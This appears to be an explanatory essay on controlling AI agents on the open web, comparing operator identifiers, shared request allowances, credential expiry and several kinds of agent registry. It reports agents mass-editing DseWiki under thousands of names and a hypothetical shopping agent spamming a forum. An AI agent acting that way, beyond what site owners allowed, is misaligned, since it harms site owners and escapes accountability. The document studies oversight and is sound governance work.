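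An operator identifier on every request would have let DseWiki's moderator block all the names with one rule. The moderator would also have known whom to contact on June 2, two weeks before the surge. As in the Wikimedia Foundation's case, the identifier would have had to come from OpenAI's network, because OpenAI didn't intend these agents to write to websites.

### Counting copies together

Who is best placed to count copies depends on where they are running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. In one, a single organisation governs every agent and can count or stop them all. In another, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules, much as bot operators do on Wikipedia. The third consists of open environments, where no central authority governs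 the agents and the controls are increasingly beyond the deploying organisation's reach. The report identifies standards for agent identity as one of the gaps.

Where sites can recognise operators, the simplest remedy is to give each operator one allowance that all its copies share. The 1,000 copies editing Wikipedia would then share twenty edits a minute, or 1.2 edits an hour each. Starting more copies would not let the operator edit any faster. A block would also apply to every copy, including any started later.

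This works badly for a company that runs agents for the public. If a railway's website limited ChatGPT Agent's users to twenty requests a minute in total, most couldn't buy a ticket. A site could instead set an allowance for each user, whom the company would identify by a code that didn't reveal their name. It could block one user for spamming, and block the whole company only if the company ignored complaints. The company could invent users to get a bigger allowance, so the site would also need a generous overall limit for the company.

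Sub-agents should inherit the operator and user identifiers of the agent that started them and share its request allowance. If a user's agent may make 100 requests an hour and starts 20 sub-agents, all 21 would share the 100. Authenticated delegation, which links an agent's credential to its user's, could pass this information from one agent to the next.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues recognised a loophole in inheritance. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one by hand, and the deployer's software will have no record that the two are related. The deployer could compare all of a user's sessions for similarities, but the researchers thought such an invasive check might be appropriate only where the stakes were high.

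Inherited identifiers also create a privacy problem, because sites could use them to track a person across the web, as they do with cookies. A deployer could prevent this by giving each site a different code for the same user. The railway could still count that user's agents, but it couldn't use the code to match the user to a bookshop's records. But sites also couldn't tell from the codes that one user was sending a few agents to each of hundreds of sites. The deployer could still see that pattern and should be required to look for it. For agents that only read and post, this seems better than letting every site track every user.

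If agents' credentials expire after an hour, a forgotten copy or a thief with a stolen credential soon loses access, even on sites that never check for revocations. One thousand copies would need 24,000 renewals a day, which software could handle easily. The issuer could also count the copies and refuse to renew their credentials after a block. But each renewal has to keep the link to the operator, or a misbehaving agent would get a clean record every hour, much as an unregistered Wikipedia editor gets a new name by clearing a cookie.

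A charge for each new identity would address the Sybil problem directly, but the right amount is hard to set. At €1 each, the 3,700 names on DseWiki would have cost €3,700, a trivial sum for OpenAI. At €100 each, they would have cost €370,000, but a student would also have to pay €100 to register one harmless bot. A waiting period has a different flaw, because 1,000 copies can wait as easily as one. Limiting each new identity to five edits a day would still allow 1,000 copies to make 5,000 edits a day.

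It would be better to make new operator identities hard to get and keep copies of an agent easy to add. Honest operators need many copies to do large jobs, but they rarely need a new identity. A registry could ask for a refundable deposit or proof of legal identity before raising an operator's limits, while letting newcomers run a low-risk agent for free.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. Any number of agents could act for it, but the law would recognise an act only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A site could then treat all the company's agents as one party, even as the agents change. Owners might try to get around this by setting up 1,000 such companies. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring founders to disclose who ultimately owns each company and publicly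 record any change, so a site could apply one limit to everything with the same owner.

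## Who could keep a registry for the open web

A site can apply one limit to all of an operator's agents only if somebody keeps a reliable list of operators. The Bot Approvals Group can keep one for English Wikipedia because the site that keeps the list also controls access. Nobody controls access to the whole web. The keeper of a registry could remove an agent's entry, but each website, hosting company and payment service would still decide for itself whether to deal with that agent.

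Wikipedia's editors also broadly agree on what a bot should do, since they are all writing the same encyclopedia. Reviewers for the whole web would have no common purpose to judge a task against. An offer to sell a used lawnmower, for example, is spam on Wikipedia but normal on a site for second-hand tools.

Wikipedia's reviewers hear about their mistakes because volunteers watch the pages that bots edit and complain on the same site where the reviewers work. DseWiki's moderator cleaned up after OpenAI's agents on June 2, but outside researchers didn't find the activity until late August. The keeper of a web registry would need a simple way for sites to report trouble. Otherwise an agent could damage one site after another without any complaints appearing in its registry entry.

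### Global bots

Even Wikimedia's own wikis, which share software and accounts, don't all follow the same rules, because each has its own community and can set its own bot policy. An operator who wants to run a bot on many wikis can apply for global bot status from the stewards, volunteers who can change an account's rights on any Wikimedia wiki.

Meta-Wiki's *Steward requests/Bot status* describes the procedure for requesting global bot status as it stood in July 2024. A request stays open for comment for at least two weeks, and the wikis receive a mass message about it. If the request succeeds, the bot can run on most of the wikis that use Wikimedia's standard bot policy.

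Elsewhere, the operator needs local permission, which means consulting the wiki's community, usually for at least a week, and then asking a local bureaucrat for the bot flag. If the wiki has no bureaucrat, a steward adds the flag. If it has no community to consult, the operator can ask the stewards directly.

Global status saves operators many repeated requests but doesn't oblige every wiki to accept their bots. A web registry could work similarly. Suppose 500 operators each want access to 10,000 sites. If they applied to every site separately, site owners would have to make five million decisions. If 9,000 of the sites agreed to admit any operator on a shared list, that would leave 500 central decisions and 500,000 local ones.

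### Lsjbot and local consent

Lsjbot illustrates why wiki communities want the final say. Sverker Johansson's bot wrote short articles, mainly about species and places, for the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray Wikipedias. In June 2013 it created the Swedish edition's millionth article, and by then it had written almost half of that edition's articles.

In 2014 Lsjbot was adding about 10,000 articles a day. At that rate it would have created 50 pages in about seven minutes. Fifty was the higher of the two figures that English Wikipedia's editors suggested for "large-scale" creation. On English Wikipedia, Johansson would have needed approval for the articles themselves, however slowly the bot wrote them.

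Critics complained that Lsjbot's articles had little meaningful content. Johansson replied that without the bot, articles were "mainly written by young, white, male nerds" and reflected their interests. The Swedish community eventually changed its mind about mass article creation, and Waray editors couldn't reach a consensus. Lsjbot stopped creating articles on both Wikipedias, though it was still doing maintenance on the Cebuano one in 2020. A single approval for every wiki could not have reflected these differences or the Swedish editors' change of mind.

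Local consent is a weaker check when a community is small. By February 2020, Lsjbot had made more than 24 million of the 29.5 million edits to the Cebuano Wikipedia, and none of the edition's ten most active editors was human. Only a handful of people may have been able to object. Many websites have a single owner, so a registry that required local consent would often depend on one busy person. Letting that person decide still seems better than leaving the decision to someone who never visits the site.

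### A state registry

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. *Article 49*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires providers, meaning developers, to register themselves and each system before selling or using it in certain high-risk areas, including schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. If a provider decides that its system in one of these areas isn't high-risk, it must still register the system and state which exemption applies. Other people can then challenge a doubtful exemption.

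According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry for a high-risk system gives:

- the provider's name, address and contact details
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to trace it
- its intended purpose, the data it uses and how it works, in brief
- the countries where it is available
- whether it is still on the market.

Providers have to keep this information up to date. The database has no field for running copies, and providers don't have to supply a cryptographic key or a network address, so a website owner couldn't rely on it to identify a visiting system.

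The database also has little information about operators. According to the Commission's FAQ, public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system, but private deployers need not. If a warehouse company bought an agent to manage its staff, the public could use the database to find out who made the agent, but not that the company was running it.

Providers have to prove their identity, with documents that vary by country, and then fill in a form. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, anyone will be able to search most entries, but only the Commission and certain national authorities will see those for law enforcement and migration. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

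Regulators can order a dangerous system off the market. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office does this for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It can make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of enforcement. Such an order binds the company, but unlike a block on Wikipedia, it doesn't switch off copies that are already running.

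Companies may technically have had to register from August 2, 2026, before the database existed. The Commission will not establish it until the second half of 2027, Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. The rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, but lawmakers did not move the separate article on registration.

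Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register is in section 5, but section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until December 2027. For now, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* is a trial version marked "POC", for proof of concept.

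Most agents that have caused trouble on wikis would not be in the database even when it opens. The Act classifies systems largely by area of use, and the listed areas don't include editing an encyclopedia or shopping. Blycha and colleagues want a much broader legal registry, independent of the companies that run agents. It would tie each entry to at least one identified person or company.

A bill in the US Senate would cover agents used for more everyday tasks. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would let people choose an agent to shop, post or manage their accounts on large platforms. The agent's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC could later remove a provider that broke the rules. Under the June draft,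 the FTC would also certify independent bodies to vet providers, according to CyberScoop.

The bill was before a Senate committee in July. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. It would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them, not offering them to shoppers.

### Registration modelled on company law

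Companies can be hard to hold responsible too, and governments have dealt with this partly by giving owners a reason to register them. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes doing the same for AI agents, with three levels of registration:

1. **Basic** registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
2. **Standard** registration also gives it a defined legal status, with protections that make registering worthwhile.
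3. **Full** registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

The main protection is limited liability, which caps what the people behind a company can lose. If they abuse it, a court can ignore the company's separate status and make them pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Werbach wants to keep the registry on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, so it wouldn't depend on one keeper. Insurers could use the registry's information to price cover for agents, and operators might then register voluntarily.

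Limited liability attracts operators by moving some of the risk to others. If an agent with a €10,000 bond does €50,000 of damage, the victim could be €40,000 short unless the operator has insurance or other assets, or a court sets aside the liability limit. The bond would have to rise with the harm an agent could do, so somebody would still have to assess each agent's permissions.

A blockchain also preserves false information as reliably as true information. Someone would have to check operators' identities before adding the operators to the registry, and someone would need the power to mark an entry as revoked. In practice, those people would be running the registry, wherever the data was stored.

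Werbach's proposal is an academic article from March 2026, but at least one government is interested in a related idea. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a plan to try out the entity in a regulatory sandbox, a limited trial under official supervision. Delaware's secretary of state co-wrote the paper, and the state is the legal home of many American companies.

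### Directories run by companies and standards bodies

Infrastructure companies already keep lists of agents, such as Cloudflare's category of signed agents, because their customers want to know which visitors to admit. Other companies sell identity checks. Otsuka and colleagues mention Vouched, which has adapted the checks that banks make on new customers, and HUMAN Security, which helps websites distinguish authorised agents from malicious bots. These products use incompatible credentials, so a site that uses one company's product may not recognise an agent that another company has verified.

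A non-profit directory could avoid some of the commercial pressure. The Agent Community Foundation hopes to run a .agent registry, which is still only a plan. Owners of public-facing agents would list them there voluntarily. Dyson supports the idea in *A critical and timely question* and discloses a role as an advisor to the foundation.

AI Frontiers published a more private version, in which an agent has a profile in a third-party registry and may let the people it deals with look up parts of that profile. Those people could ignore the profile for a trivial exchange or check several details before a large payment. A neutral third party would hold sensitive information and release it through legal process if the agent caused harm. This would not require a new law or government agency, but an operator who expected complaints would have little reason to join.

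Standards bodies don't usually run directories, but they can make it possible for several directories to work together. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity. It requested comments by April 2 on how to identify agents, authorise them and keep records that they or their operators couldn't later deny (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November conference session (Galluzzo, 2026). There is clearly demand for a standard, but Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper contained no guidance on how to build one. The AI AGENT Act would give NIST the firmer task of identifying or developing open standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration.

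Singapore's work is also guidance. Otsuka and colleagues list a January 2026 governance framework for agents and an earlier addendum on securing them, which covers identity spoofing and agent authentication. A company could use this advice to manage its own agents better, but a website owner would still need a directory to look up a stranger's agent.

### A list for each site

The remaining option is for every site to keep its own list, as Wikipedia does. This needs no new institution, and the people who decide about an agent are the ones who will have to deal with it. Libera.Chat goes further and leaves many decisions to the people who run each channel.

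If each site keeps its own registry, sites have to repeat each other's reviews. Wikipedia has volunteers who can review a bot's code and trial edits, while a small forum may have one moderator who has never seen an agent's source code. The people who run a site also won't know that an agent has been blocked elsewhere unless somebody tells them.

Werbach's registry and many of the private directories are mainly proposals, so some details in this comparison describe how they would most likely work rather than settled rules.

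| | EU database | Werbach's registry | Private directory | Each site's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters the data | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems | Whoever registers the agent | The agent's owner | The operator, by applying |
| Who checks it | Officials check the provider's identity | Whoever has authority to add entries | The directory's staff or an outside verifier | The site's staff or volunteers |
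| Who can see it | Everyone, with exceptions for sensitive areas | Probably everyone, at least for basic details | Customers, or people the owner permits | The site's staff, or everyone on Wikipedia |
| Who can remove an agent | Regulators, by ordering it off the market | A court or an appointed keeper | The directory's keeper | The site's administrators |
| Who pays | Taxpayers for the database, providers for their paperwork | Operators, through fees and bonds | Owners or the keeper's customers | The site |

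### A shopping agent on a small forum

A hypothetical forum has 400 members who repair old lawnmowers. Someone asks a commercial shopping agent to find a discontinued blade, and overnight it posts the same request in 900 discussions. The forum's owner spends the weekend deleting the posts and pays a technician €200 to repair the search index. The owner wants to stop the agent, find out who runs it and recover the money.

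The EU database has no entry for the agent because shopping isn't one of its high-risk areas, so the owner couldn't use it to find anyone to contact.

The agent might be listed in the FTC's registry under the AI AGENT Act if it also shopped on large platforms. The June draft covered platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month, so the forum would be far too small to be covered. But the forum's owner could complain to the FTC, and the company would worry much more about losing access to those platforms than about a ban from one forum. The bill doesn't settle who would pay for the damage.

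**Werbach's registry** could link the agent's identifier to its operator. If the agent were fully registered and its bond covered strangers as well as customers, the owner might recover the €200 from the bond. The claim would have to be cheap and quick to make, because €200 isn't worth hiring a lawyer over. Basic registration would give the owner an identifier but no guaranteed money.

**A private directory** would be useful if the forum's host already checked visitors against it. The host could refuse the agent, and the forum's owner could report it to the directory's keeper, who might have received the same complaint from thirty other forums. A fair keeper would then suspend the agent's listing, but a large fee from the agent's owner might make the keeper slower to act.

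**The forum's own list** is the fastest remedy. The owner can block the agent's account in a minute and require permission before any agent posts again. This wouldn't reveal who ran the agent or recover the €200, and the agent could do the same thing to another forum that night.

A forum block and an entry in a shared registry would be more useful together than either alone, because the forum can act immediately while the registry's keeper finds out who is responsible for the damage. If the agent carries no identifier, only the block is certain to work.

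### Favouritism, hobbyists and dead entries

A company that decides which agents sites admit may have agents of its own, and it could approve them in a day while leaving a competitor's application waiting for months. The AI AGENT Act would forbid large platforms from favouring their own agents and require them to report refusals to the FTC. Whoever keeps a registry should follow a similar rule, and ideally let someone else decide on its own agents. Wikipedia's reviewers already do this on a small scale, as when Primefac had to wait for another reviewer's permission.

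Strict rules can also unintentionally favour large companies. The discussion draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) counts a user who operates an agent as a provider. A student who wrote a shopping agent for personal use on a large platform could therefore face registration and duties meant for companies. The bill as introduced requires agents to protect their users' data and keep real-time records that others can audit. These duties make sense for a company that serves strangers, but they protect nobody when the student is the agent's only user. A registry could exempt agents that serve only their operator and stay under a modest activity limit, while still asking for a working contact address.

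Even honest entries go out of date, because companies close and people change email addresses. If 2% of contact addresses stopped working each month, more than a fifth would be out of date after a year. Checking them every three months would keep the share to about 6%. A change to an agent's model or permissions is harder to detect, so operators should have to report those changes and be suspended if they hide them.

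Conflicts between countries make a single world registry unlikely. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that some EU, US and Chinese obligations on AI identity cannot be reconciled. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules but breaks China's rules on labelling AI-generated content. A government could also use a registry to shut out foreign competitors.

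Several registries with a common format would be more realistic, and each site could choose which ones to accept. A forum in Portugal might accept entries from an EU registry and a non-profit directory, but ask operators registered anywhere else to apply directly. Wikis make a similar choice when they decide whether to admit global bots.
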